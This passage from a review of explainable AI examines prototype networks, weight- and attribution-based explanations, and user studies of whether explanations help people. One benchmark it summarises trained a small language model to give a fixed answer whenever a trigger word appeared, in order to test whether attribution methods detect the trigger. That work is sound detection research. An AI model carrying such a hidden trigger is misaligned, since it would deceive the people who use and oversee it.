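The best match for both images is the royal penguin's beak, with a similarity of 8. But the first image scores 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, while the second scores 137 for emperor and 115 for royal. Saying "It has a royal penguin's beak" therefore doesn't explain either prediction, because it is true of both images.

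An abductive latent explanation is a set of facts about the network's internal values that is sufficient for the prediction, so that every image with the same facts gets the same class. "Latent" refers to the internal space, and "abductive" is the term in logic for reasoning from an outcome to conditions that would account for it. The simplest method adds prototypes in order of similarity until the prediction is certain. For the first penguin, it works as follows:

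1. The explanation starts with the royal's beak, at 8. Every other similarity must lie between 0 and 8. In the worst case, the emperor prototypes and the shared one are at 8 and the royal's crest is at 0. Emperor would then win by 216 to 120, so one prototype is not enough.
2. The method adds the emperor's neck patch, at 3. The remaining similarities can now be at most 3. In the worst case, royal still wins by 95 to 81, so the prediction is certain.

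The sufficient explanation includes a part that counts against the predicted class. That part matters because, as the second-best match, it limits how strong any unlisted evidence could be.

More elaborate methods use geometry. If a patch is at distance 1 from one prototype, and that prototype is at distance 5 from a second, the patch must be between 4 and 6 from the second. The explanation can then leave out the patch's distance to the second prototype, because the other two distances already limit it. These explanations cover pairs of patches and prototypes, not just the best match for each prototype.

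*Beyond L₂*, an extension from August 2026, adapted both approaches to networks that don't use ordinary distances. It compared five architectures on Oxford Flowers (102 kinds of flower), the pet breeds and the birds of CUB. The table shows the average number of prototypes needed to guarantee a prediction, using the methods that use only each prototype's best match. For PIP-Net, the table gives the result from the better of two such methods. The Gaussian network is a version of ProtoPNet in which each prototype has its own width.

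| Network | Flowers | Pets | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 199 | 99 | 314 |
| ProtoPool | not trained | not trained | 67 |
| TesNet | 295 | about 16 | 58 |
| Gaussian | 257 | 63 | 95 |
| PIP-Net | 103 | 30 | 18 |

ProtoPNet has ten prototypes per bird species, so an explanation that shows all ten for the predicted species contains about 3% of the number needed for a guarantee. PIP-Net needs the fewest on birds and flowers. Its weights are so sparse that a few prototypes determine the predicted class's score exactly. The number needed varies a lot between photographs. For PIP-Net on birds, the mean is 18 and the standard deviation is 38, so some photographs need far more than the mean.

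The geometric methods usually produced longer lists and took much more time. For ProtoPNet on birds, the simple method took about one second per photograph, while the tightest geometric method took 41 minutes on average and produced 1,349 pairs of patches and prototypes. For TesNet and the Gaussian network, the geometric methods exceeded the time limit on this dataset.

These numbers overstate how much information a prediction depends on. The worst case allows any combination of similarities within the limits, including ones that no photograph could produce, such as a bird with the head of every species at once. If the methods could rule these out, shorter lists might be enough. Removing redundant prototypes after training would also shorten the lists.

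A guarantee also covers only the steps after the backbone. It proves that certain similarities lead to the classification "royal penguin", but the proof could be equally valid if the network had matched the royal's beak to a bird's stomach. Abductive explanations therefore solve the problem of selection but not the problems with pictures and internal similarity.

### Scoring explanations automatically

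Most of these experiments examine one weakness at a time. Schlinge and colleagues combined 22 metrics, 13 of them new to this field, to compare ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net. The metrics cover five questions:

- How many prototypes and weights does the network use?
- Do different prototypes respond to different things?
- Do similarities stay the same after slight changes in brightness, colour, sharpness or compression?
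- Does each prototype stay on the object, and on the same part of it?
- Does the highlighted area include the pixels that matter?

All three networks had a ResNet-50 backbone with a 7 × 7 grid. The datasets were CUB, car models, animals against varying backgrounds, and a task in which the network lists an animal's visible attributes. Schlinge and colleagues concluded that PIP-Net was the most interpretable. It was also the most accurate on all four datasets. The results for CUB show why it did well on the first question:

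| Network | Accuracy | Prototypes in use | Active in an average photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2% | 2,000 | 1,348 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3% | 205 | 168 |
| PIP-Net | 74.0% | 858 | 68 |

A prototype counts as active if its similarity is more than a tenth of the highest similarity, whether or not it has a weight for the predicted class. PIP-Net's prototypes also overlapped least and were the most stable when the images changed slightly. The stability was to be expected, because PIP-Net trains on altered copies of each image. It suggests that such training helps against the compression problem, though the test used much lighter compression than Hoffmann and colleagues did.

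The ranking varies by measure. On photographs of animals with varying backgrounds, ProtoPool had about 3 active prototypes per photograph, compared with 71 for PIP-Net. PIP-Net also relied more on the background, both in these photographs and in the attribute task.

No network did well on consistency, which measures whether a prototype stays on the same part of the bird across photographs. A prototype might seem to represent the wing in one photograph and cover several other parts in the next. This is a serious problem because part-prototypes are meant to represent a recognisable part. Users can't detect it from a single explanation, which shows only one pair of pictures.

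Schlinge and colleagues also tested ProtoPNet's method for removing prototypes that respond to the background. It removed about 5% of them on CUB and hardly changed the scores. Accuracy fell by about one point, which is within the variation between runs, so the experiment doesn't show whether the removed prototypes had contributed to the decisions.

The networks were 5 to 10 points less accurate on birds and cars than their designers had reported, partly because the researchers standardized the training. PIP-Net, for example, originally used a 28 × 28 grid, which can locate small parts more precisely. The comparison shows how the designs behave under the same conditions, but the best versions of the networks might have ranked differently.

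### Partly interpretable or fully interpretable?

Saralajew and colleagues call their shallow models inherently interpretable, but they consider it misleading to call a deep prototype network interpretable, because nobody can tell from the backbone why two images end up close together or far apart. They argue that such a network is at best partially interpretable, because it gives insight only into the final classification step, and only if the weights in that step are sensible. They say the same of their own deep network, and add that users may read their own expectations into its components.

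The experiments support the first half of this view. Alignment losses, limits on the weights and formal guarantees all connect the prototypes more closely to either the picture or the decision. None of them explains why the backbone gave two patches similar features, and the network that learned from compression traces shows that the reason can be quite different from what a user would guess. Partial interpretability is still useful, because with a black box users can't even see which stored cases the decision depends on.

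Prototype explanations are more likely to show what the model computed when the model is shallow, because every step is visible. In the clinic's model, the two markers' contributions add up exactly to the squared distance from a prototype, so no Shapley estimate is needed. The model assigns the class of the nearest prototype and has no weights that could let a more distant prototype determine the class.

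But even when the calculation is visible, the prototypes may not be meaningful, because they may not resemble any real patient. Shallow models also fail Hoffmann and colleagues' condition on images, as the earlier example of the shifted stroke shows. Unlike with a deep network, a user can verify the distances by hand, but these distances don't measure what a person means by "similar". Full interpretability therefore requires features whose differences mean something to the reader, as blood markers do and single pixels generally don't.

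## How reliable are weight-based explanations?

Weights read from a model, such as linear coefficients or relevance matrices, are exact, but they can still mislead people about which features matter in the world. Post-hoc estimates from methods such as LIME or SHAP have the same problem and can also be wrong about the model.

### Exact weights can still mislead

Suppose that the clinic measures a blood marker with two machines that always agree, and uses both readings as features. A linear model multiplies the readings by two weights and predicts illness if the total is above 5. These three models make the same prediction for every patient:

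| Weights | Score for readings (6, 6) | Score if the second machine fails, (6, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 6 | 6 |
| (0, 1) | 6 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 6 | 3 |

Each pair of weights describes its model exactly, as the last column shows. But a doctor would conclude from the first pair that only the first reading matters, and from the second pair that only the second one does. The patients' data can't show which conclusion is right because the two readings never differ. Even the weights (5, −4) give the same predictions, although they suggest that a high second reading is a sign of health.

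In *Interpretation of Linear Classifiers by Means of Feature Relevance Bounds*, Göpfert, Pfannschmidt and colleagues (2017) call a feature strongly relevant if dropping it loses information that no other feature supplies, and weakly relevant if other features can replace it. Both readings are weakly relevant, but a single set of weights doesn't reveal that. Similarly, Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues point out that a classifier for Alzheimer's disease may need only a few brain regions, even if the disease also affects others.

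A feature can also have a large weight without being related to what the model predicts. Suppose marker A rises with both illness and dehydration, while marker B rises only with dehydration. The difference A − B then isolates the illness, so a good model gives B a weight of −1 even though B is unrelated to the illness. Statisticians call B a suppressor variable. *Scrutinizing XAI Using Linear Ground-Truth Data with Suppressor Variables* reports that some attribution methods highlight such features too.

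### Weight decay settles the matter by convention

Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights. This sum is 1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1), 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5) and 41 for (5, −4), so weight decay selects the even split. The answer is then unique, but it is determined by the penalty rather than the patient data. An L1 (lasso) penalty, which sums the absolute values of the weights, is 1 for (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), so it cannot be used to choose among them.

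The even split also depends on the units. If the second machine reported values twice as large, the weights with the smallest sum of squares that give the same predictions would be (0.2, 0.4), and the second reading would contribute 80% of the score. Standardising the features removes this effect, but the weight is still divided among the copies. With ten machines, each reading would get a weight of 0.1. A different marker with a weight of 0.2 would then look twice as important as any one of them, although the ten readings together have five times its weight.

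Relevance matrices have the same ambiguity, because GMLVQ measures distance after a linear transformation of the features. If the transformation uses only the first reading, the diagonal of the relevance matrix is (1, 0). If it averages the two readings, the diagonal is (0.5, 0.5) after rescaling, but no patient's diagnosis changes. *Regularization and improved interpretation of linear data mappings and adaptive distance measures* (Strickert, Hammer and colleagues, 2013) proposes choosing the equivalent transformation with the smallest squared weights before interpreting it.

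In *Inferring Feature Relevances from Metric Learning*, Schulz, Mokbel and colleagues tested GMLVQ on artificial data for which they knew which features mattered. Three of the six features were noisy copies of one signal, a fourth carried a separate signal that the model also needed, and the last two were useless. GMLVQ made no errors, but judging by its weights, two of the copies were half as important as the fourth feature and the other copy was useless. A squared penalty gave the copies equal weights, which didn't show that any one of them could be dropped. Lasso ranked the copies in an order that depended only on the noise.

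Schulz and colleagues therefore report a range for each feature instead of a single weight. It runs from the smallest to the largest weight the feature can have without changing the model's output or increasing the sum of absolute weights. For the clinic's two readings, both ranges run from 0 to 1, so the doctor can see that the model could use either reading alone. A strongly relevant feature has a range starting above zero. In a dataset describing wines by 256 infrared measurements, every range started at zero, so no single measurement was indispensable.

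### Equally accurate models with different explanations

This can also happen when features are not exact copies of each other. In *Iterated Relevance Matrix Analysis (IRMA) for the identification of class-discriminative subspaces*, Lövdal and Biehl trained GMLVQ on 30 measurements of breast cells from 569 patients. They then trained it again without the direction in the data that the first model had relied on. The balanced accuracy was virtually identical, yet the two most important features in the second model had looked irrelevant in the first. A researcher who had trained only one model might have stopped studying them. Repeating the procedure gives a fuller picture of which features are relevant. Over the first four models, two features were always relevant and five never were.

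Different training methods can also give different weights to the same features. Schulz and colleagues trained GMLVQ and a nearest-neighbour method with the same kind of relevance matrix on 32 steroid markers from patients with adrenal tumours. The error rates on 37 test patients were 3% and 5%, a difference of one patient. The two matrices gave high weight to a few of the same markers but often emphasised different ones.

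Kaden, Karimi and colleagues studied this systematically in *Evaluation of Rashomon Sets for Determination of Stable and Plausible Model Explanations* (ESANN, April 2026). They trained 100 very small neural networks, each with a single layer of weights, on each of three datasets: diabetes, wheat seeds and adrenal tumours. They kept the networks with about average accuracy and calculated two profiles of feature importance for each. The first came directly from the weights, using the same formula as a relevance matrix. The second used exact Shapley values, which measure how much each feature changes the output. A clustering algorithm then grouped networks with similar profiles.

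| Dataset | Accuracy | Rank correlation between the two profiles | Groups by weights | Groups by Shapley values | Agreement between groupings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 87.9% | 0.88 | 3 | 2 | 0.26 |
| Wheat seeds | 99.7% | 0.53 | 3 | 2 | 0.09 |
| Adrenal tumours | 87.9% | 0.80 | 2 | 3 | 0.07 |

An agreement of 1 means identical groupings, and 0 is the level expected by chance. Equally accurate networks fell into two or three groups, but the members of each group depended almost entirely on how the researchers measured importance. This may be because the weight profile also counts weights that raise every class's score equally, which barely affect the decision.

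Kaden and colleagues suggest showing the two or three profiles to experts, who could judge which is plausible. This is manageable, but the low agreement makes it doubtful that the groups are distinct strategies. Profiles of the same kind also had correlations of about 0.9 or higher, so the groups may differ only in details. The study did not include prototype models, but Kaden and colleagues plan to compare them with these networks.

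### How LIME and SHAP obtain their numbers

In a deeper network, no single set of weights links the features to the output, so a separate method has to estimate each feature's influence.

LIME makes many altered copies of a case and records the model's output for each. It then fits a linear model to these outputs, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists drawbacks including unstable results and the need to choose in advance how many features the linear model may use.

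SHAP estimates Shapley values, which ProtoPFaith calculated for pixels. For a patient, the calculation starts from a baseline, such as an average patient, and replaces the baseline's features with the real patient's values one at a time. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the model's output when that feature is replaced, averaged over all possible orders. With 30 features, there are more than a billion combinations to evaluate, so SHAP usually relies on approximations or on shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

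Even exact Shapley values leave out a lot. Suppose that a patient is positive on two tests, and the baseline is a patient who is negative on both. Consider three models:

- One outputs 1 only if both tests are positive.
- One outputs 1 if at least one test is positive.
- One adds 0.5 for each positive test.

In the first model, whichever test comes second adds 1 and the other adds nothing. In the second model, whichever comes first adds 1. Averaged over both orders, each test gets 0.5 in all three models. LIME's coefficients are also 0.5 in all three if it weights the four combinations of results equally. The explanations for this patient are therefore identical, even though the models would give different predictions for a patient with only one positive test. This is the reverse of the two-machine example, where one set of predictions had many exact explanations.

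The contributions also depend on the baseline. The clinic's linear model, 3A + B, gave the patient at (3, 3) contributions of 9 and 3, which assumes a baseline of zero for both markers. If the baseline is the point halfway between the two prototypes, (4.5, 2.5), the contributions are −4.5 and 0.5. Marker A then counts against illness instead of for it, though both calculations are correct.

### Sanity checks on gradient maps

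A common method for images is the gradient map, which shows how much the class score would change if each pixel changed slightly. In a linear model, the gradient is the weights. Guided backpropagation produces cleaner pictures by discarding negative values as it works backwards through the network.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels and compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels. Plain gradients and GradCAM, which uses the features of a late layer, passed both tests. Maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed when the weights became random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple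 program that outlines objects without any training.

Some other methods gave mixed results. One of them, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one. Its maps still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, although the pattern of positive and negative values had changed completely. People judging the maps by eye could have missed this change.

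Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the test images may explain why the maps look alike. If a digit is the only thing in the picture, even an untrained network may respond mainly to the digit, so its map should resemble a trained network's. They added a rectangle or a circle to some images of digits and trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the shape. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the object each network was trained to recognise, and the map for an untrained network looked different.

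This shows that guided backpropagation can reflect what a network has learned, but with ordinary photographs, a user still couldn't tell from the map whether the network was trained or random. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that passing the checks proves little, since both plain gradients and guided backpropagation pass the modified version. Researchers still use the original check as a minimum requirement, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

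### The dispute over attention weights

Many language models contain attention layers, which combine information from different words in a weighted average. Researchers disagree about whether these weights, which add up to 1, can be read as each word's share of the decision. *This Reads Like That* (Fanconi, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2023) summarises Jain and Wallace's 2019 argument against this reading, which is that attention weights can be uncorrelated with gradient-based importance and that different attention weights can produce equivalent predictions. Also in 2019, Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that a second explanation does not refute the first.

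The disagreement is partly about what an explanation should do. If two words have identical internal representations, moving all the attention from one to the other leaves the average unchanged, just as moving weight between the clinic's two machines does. The attention weights still record exactly how the network formed that average, but they don't show which word the prediction depended on. The lack of correlation with gradients is also inconclusive, because gradients are an imperfect standard. More fundamentally, a word's representation usually contains information from surrounding words, so in "not good", a high attention weight on "good" may reflect the word "not".

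### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Attribution methods often contradict each other. *Position* (2026) cites earlier findings that LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients frequently disagreed on four real-world datasets, and that many popular methods did no better than random at identifying important features in ROAR, a 2019 benchmark. On real data, though, nobody knows which attributions are correct.

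Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, avoided this problem by building networks by hand, so that they knew what each one computed. These are the average squared errors of four methods on three kinds of network:

| Method | Weighted sum | Conflicting features | Interacting features |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME (ordinary linear fit) | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 |
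| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 |

All four methods were perfect on a weighted sum, where no estimate is needed because the weights can be read directly. They did worse when one feature could cancel another, as when a fever-reducing drug makes a normal temperature uninformative. Kernel SHAP and Shapley value sampling estimate the same quantities, but Kernel SHAP's error was more than eight times as large on conflicting features, so the method of approximation affects accuracy. The correct answers depend on a baseline, usually zero, so some of the errors may reflect a different convention.

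The benchmark also exposed an error in a popular library's implementation of DeepLIFT, another attribution method. The library applied a normalisation step in the wrong place, which produced an average error score of 63 on a test where the correct calculation scored 0.

In another test, Lee and colleagues trained a small language model to give a fixed answer whenever a prompt contained a certain trigger word. A score of 1 means that a method attributed the answer entirely to the trigger. Removing one word at a time scored 1.00, Shapley value sampling 0.67, LIME 0.37, Kernel SHAP 0.14 and integrated gradients 0.04. The test is ideal for removing one word at a time because a single word determines the answer. That method would fail if either of two words were enough, because removing only one would not change the answer.

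Correlated features make estimates less reliable too. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested SHAP and LIME on sets of almost equally good models, using a rank-based measure of faithfulness on which random attributions score about 0. SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME 0.71 on housing data, but only 0.29 and 0.31 on wine data with 11 correlated chemical measurements.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP with the weights of a linear classifier trained on 116 internal features of a language model. The researchers artificially changed each feature and measured the effect. The weights predicted the direction of the effects moderately well, with a correlation of 0.41. SHAP's correlation was −0.05, indistinguishable from zero, although it predicted the size of the effects to some extent (0.26). The result for direction is less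 damaging to SHAP than it sounds, because a Shapley value in a linear model is the weight multiplied by the feature's difference from its baseline, so its sign changes when the feature falls below the baseline. The weight is the better guide to what increasing a feature would do.

Whether SHAP or LIME is more stable depends on the test. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026), SHAP's feature rankings were generally more stable. But *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) found Kernel SHAP more sensitive than LIME, with an average score of 1.36 against 0.18 in one group of cases. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared a forest trained on ordinary data with one trained on data with numerical values sorted into bins. Accuracy was nearly the same, but SHAP's attributions changed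 almost three times as much as LIME's. These results can all be right, because attributions can change a lot while the ranking of features stays the same.

#### Measures of faithfulness disagree

Two common measures of an explanation are sufficiency and comprehensiveness. An explanation is sufficient if the model's output stays the same when only the highlighted features remain, and comprehensive if the output drops when those features are removed. Suppose an explanation for the patient with two positive tests highlights only the first test. If either test alone is enough for the prediction, the explanation is sufficient but not comprehensive. If the prediction requires both tests, the explanation is comprehensive but not sufficient.

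Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that these two measures and a third can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. This has legal consequences in the United States, where lenders must give the principal reasons for refusing a loan and could choose the measure that favours the reasons they prefer to give. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the explanation's purpose must justify the choice of measure, since "faithful" alone doesn't determine it. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows, for two popular tests on images, that even a single measure's ranking can depend on what replaces the removed features.

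### Weights and prototypes on the same criteria

Lisboa and colleagues include faithfulness, stability and intelligibility in their minimum requirements for explanations. The table applies similar criteria to weights and prototypes.

| | Weights read from a linear model | Weights estimated afterwards | Shallow prototypes | Deep prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact? | Yes | Rarely, for complex models | Yes | Only after the backbone |
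| Unique? | Not if features are correlated | Depends on the baseline and method | No, different prototypes can share a border | No, even arbitrary prototypes can work |
| Stable? | With suitable regularisation | Varies with the method and test | Fairly, if training keeps them near the data | Often not between training runs |
| Meaningful units? | If the features are meaningful | If the features are meaningful | If the features are meaningful | Familiar pictures, but the match may rest on something else |

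Shallow models can be explained more exactly than deep ones, whether they use prototypes or weights, so exactness is no reason to prefer prototypes. For a deep network, the choice is between prototypes, which explain only the last step exactly, and estimates, which cover the whole network but may be wrong.

Neither weights nor prototypes are unique, but prototypes are easier to interpret when features are correlated. If the clinic's two machines give readings of about 4 for healthy people and 6 for ill people, typical prototypes are (4, 4) and (6, 6). A doctor can see that both readings are higher in ill patients, whichever machine the model relies on. Prototypes also help with the suppressor variable, marker B. Its weight is −1, but its value is the same in the healthy and ill prototypes, so the doctor can see that B is not itself a sign of illness.

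The prototypes don't show that the model uses B at all. When there are hundreds of features, they also don't show which differences matter. GMLVQ's relevance matrix can show both, provided that the designers standardise the features, regularise the matrix and keep the prototypes near real cases.

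## Which kind of explanation helps people more?

Neither examples nor feature weights help people more by every measure. People usually prefer examples, except when the input is text. When people have to predict a model's output, weights have helped with tabular data and prototypes have helped with edited inputs. In a direct comparison, examples helped people more than weights did in deciding when to rely on a model. However, few experiments have compared learned prototypes with weights on the same task, and even fewer have involved experts.

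### What a user study has to compare

Suppose doctors diagnose 70% of patients correctly on their own, 80% when they see a model's prediction, and 81% when they also see an explanation. A study that compared only the first and last figures would find a gain of 11 percentage points, but the explanation contributed only one of them. To measure the effect of the explanation, researchers need a group that sees the prediction without it. They also need a group that works alone to find out whether the model helps at all.

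Researchers also disagree about what to measure. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann et al., 2022) reviewed 97 user studies that measured trust, understanding, usability or the joint performance of people and AI. Explanations generally made people feel they understood a model better, but had mixed effects when researchers tested that understanding. An explanation that people like may therefore teach them little about the model.

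### Which explanations do people prefer?

Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020) ran the largest comparison of preferences, in *How Can I Explain This to You?*. They recruited 455 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. For each question, participants saw an input, a neural network's prediction and two explanations, and chose the better explanation. The networks recognised objects in photographs, labelled tweets as positive or negative, identified spoken words, and classified heartbeats from electrical recordings.

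One of the six methods showed the training cases whose internal features were most similar to the input's. Like learned prototypes, these stored cases explain a prediction by comparison. The other methods highlighted or scored parts of the input. The table covers four of the six methods and shows how often participants chose each one when it was one of the two options, so 50% means no preference.

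| Explanation | Photographs | Tweets | Spoken words | Heartbeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar training cases | 89.6% | 43.7% | 70.9% | 84.8% |
| LIME | 47.7% | 70.4% | not tested | not tested |
| SHAP | 33.7% | 59.9% | 34.7% | 32.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ (heatmap) | 50.8% | not tested | 48.1% | 42.0% |

Jeyakumar and colleagues think people dislike highlighting when it contradicts their intuition. A heatmap for a photograph of an aeroplane might highlight the sky, for instance. But if the network did rely on the sky, the heatmap would have revealed a serious flaw, and would score worse in a preference test for doing so. An explanation that showed a picture of another aeroplane would look sensible whatever the network relied on.

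The results for tweets fit this account. The most similar training tweets often seemed unrelated to the input, whereas LIME marked words as positive or negative much as a person would. In each case, participants preferred the explanation closer to how they would have justified the answer themselves.

All participants saw the network's prediction, so the differences come from the explanations, not the prediction. But participants did not have to use the explanations, so the study can't show which kind is more useful.

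### Can people predict what the model will do?

A stricter test is simulatability, which is how well a person who has seen explanations can predict the model's output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested LIME, a prototype network and three other methods this way. They used models that classified film reviews as positive or negative, and models that predicted from a table of personal data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. After exclusions, they had 2,166 responses from 29 students, all with some training in computer science or statistics.

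The basic version of the test had four steps:

1. Students studied 16 examples, each with the correct answer and the model's prediction.
2. They predicted the model's output for new cases.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the output for the same new cases again.

In the second version, students saw a case with the model's prediction and had to predict the model's output for an edited version of the case. They did this first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one. In both versions, the researchers balanced cases that the model got right with cases that it got wrong, so students couldn't succeed just by working out the correct answer.

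The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the students' accuracy. The last column is for a combination of LIME, prototypes and two other methods. The top two rows and the bottom two rows divide the same responses in different ways.

| Test | Accuracy before | LIME | Prototypes | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | 70.7% | +11.3 | +1.7 | +0.3 |
| Film reviews | 62.7% | +1.0 | +3.7 | +3.8 |
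| New cases | 69.7% | +5.7 | −2.6 | −2.1 |
| Edited cases | 63.1% | +5.3 | +9.5 | +7.4 |

Of these gains, only LIME's on tables and the prototypes' on edited cases were statistically significant. Both make sense, because LIME gives weights that a student can apply to another person's data, while a prototype shows a similar case that may still be similar after a small edit. In one example, the model had classified a review as positive although the review said that the film "pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two". Only three of six students correctly predicted that the model would also classify an edited version as positive. After they saw the matching prototype, another lukewarm review that called its film acceptable, five of the six got it right.

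The evidence that either method is better is weak, however. Each gain has a margin of error of roughly 9 to 10 points, so even LIME's lead of almost 10 points over prototypes on tables could be due to chance. The five methods and four rows also give 20 comparisons, and one in 20 would reach the usual level of significance by chance even if no explanation had any effect.

Two features of the study design make the comparison harder to interpret. The prototype explanations also listed up to six feature scores, so they were not purely example-based. The two groups of students were also predicting the behavior of different models, because the prototype explanations came from a separate network with prototypes built in, while LIME explained an ordinary network.

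The students had to predict the model's output, so its advice could not inflate their scores. But in the second round they saw the same examples again, this time with explanations, so some of the gains may come from practice.

Hase and Bansal also asked students to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. The ratings did not predict whether the explanation helped. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. The combination was among the highest-rated explanations but brought no significant gain. The preferences in Jeyakumar and colleagues' study therefore may not show which explanations are useful.

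### Do people see the same similarities as the network?

A prototype explanation assumes that people can see why the network matched a prototype to a part of the image. The largest test of this for part-prototype networks is by Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*. They trained six such networks on birds, cars, and a small set of cats, dogs and related animals, and recruited online workers who had passed a qualifying test. The workers answered three questions:

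- Does the prototype show a relevant, identifying part of the animal or car?
- Does the part of the new image that the network matched to the prototype look similar to it?
- Which class did the network choose, judging by its ten best-matching prototypes?

For the first two questions, the table shows how often workers said yes. For the third, it shows how often they were right.

| Network | Relevant part | Similar match | Class guessed correctly |
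|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |

No network did well on similarity. Workers accepted almost all of TesNet's prototypes as relevant parts, but in more than half of its matches, they did not see the similarity the network had computed. These matches used the prototypes that mattered most for each prediction, so unimportant matches can't explain the result.

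Davoodi and colleagues also confirmed that a deep network can be accurate without matching its prototypes to image parts in a meaningful way. On the animal dataset, TesNet reached about 88% accuracy with one prototype for each of seven classes, although those prototypes looked very little like the parts they matched.

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) found the same gap by asking people to rate the similarity of each match. If the networks judged similarity as people do, these ratings would have a strong positive correlation with the networks' own similarity scores. The correlation was 0.06 for ProtoTree, and the rank correlations for ProtoPNet were −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in another. Neither ProtoPNet figure differs significantly from zero, and the published significance levels imply only about ten data points each, so both are imprecise. Davoodi and colleagues criticise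 fine-grained ratings because people interpret them differently, but their own simpler questions led to the same conclusion.

#### Guessing the class is easier than it sounds

The high scores in the last column of the table seem to contradict this. Workers could guess ProtoPNet's decision 96% of the time without seeing the similarities, probably because the explanation gave a class number for each prototype, along with a confidence score. Workers also learned from the instructions that the network decides by how similar and how frequent the prototypes are. If seven of the ten prototypes belonged to class 12, a worker could answer "12" without looking at any of the pictures.

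Davoodi and colleagues also tested only images for which the ten best-matching prototypes were enough to reproduce the network's decision. ProtoPool met this condition for 12% of bird images, and even 100 of its 202 prototypes reproduced only 39% of its decisions. ProtoPool shares prototypes between classes, which keeps the model small but makes its decisions harder to follow. Workers saw up to three class numbers for each prototype, so they could not simply count the prototypes for each class.

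Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, removed the class numbers. They showed 15 people the prototypes for one of ten everyday classes, such as toasters or airliners, and asked which class it was. People were right 98% of the time with ProtoPNet and 55% with ProtoTree, where many classes share the first few prototypes on a path. But only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's seemed useful to everyone. People can recognise a toaster from a few good pictures, so a high score doesn't mean most of the prototypes make sense.

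### Can people tell right predictions from wrong ones?

Explanations would be most valuable if they helped people notice a model's mistakes. Kim and colleagues tested whether they do in 19 studies, each with 50 online participants. They compared prototypes from ProtoPNet and ProtoTree with weight-based heatmaps from GradCAM and BagNet. BagNet is a network that adds up evidence from small image regions and can display that evidence exactly.

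In the first task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In the second, they saw explanations for four possible classes and had to pick the correct one. The researchers left out the names of the classes so that participants could not rely on what they knew about birds. These are the results for the bird photographs:

| | GradCAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
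|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right predictions judged to be right | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Wrong predictions judged to be right | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Correct class picked from four, model right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| Correct class picked from four, model wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | not tested | not tested |

An ideal explanation would give 100% in the first row and 0% in the second, a gap of 100 points. ProtoPNet had the largest gap, at 20 points, but BagNet's was almost the same, at 18. GradCAM and ProtoTree had gaps of only 5 and 3 points. Most people accepted most wrong predictions whichever explanation they saw, which Kim and colleagues describe as confirmation bias.

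In the second task, GradCAM did clearly best when the model was right, with participants picking the correct class 71% of the time. When the model was wrong, they picked the correct class only 26% of the time, about as often as by guessing, though 54% could identify the class the model had chosen. The heatmaps thus helped participants identify the model's choice but not judge whether it was correct, and anyone who followed the most convincing heatmap would have repeated the model's mistakes. ProtoPNet might have the same weakness, but the researchers did not test it on wrong predictions in this task. They put overall performance on the four-option task at about 40%.

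Participants saw simplified versions of these explanations, with ProtoPNet's matches but not the similarity scores and weights, and only the last two decisions of ProtoTree, because pilot studies had shown that the full tree was overwhelming. Even so, a ProtoPNet study took 13.6 minutes on average, about twice as long as a GradCAM study. Participants answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly, so ProtoTree's poor results did not come from difficulty with decision trees and were more likely due to the pictures.

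Leaving out the class names separates the explanation from the model's advice, because any score above chance must come from the explanation. But it also makes the task artificial, because in practice a user would see the name of the predicted species and could look it up. The study doesn't measure how much an explanation helps a user who already has the name.

#### How much accuracy would people give up?

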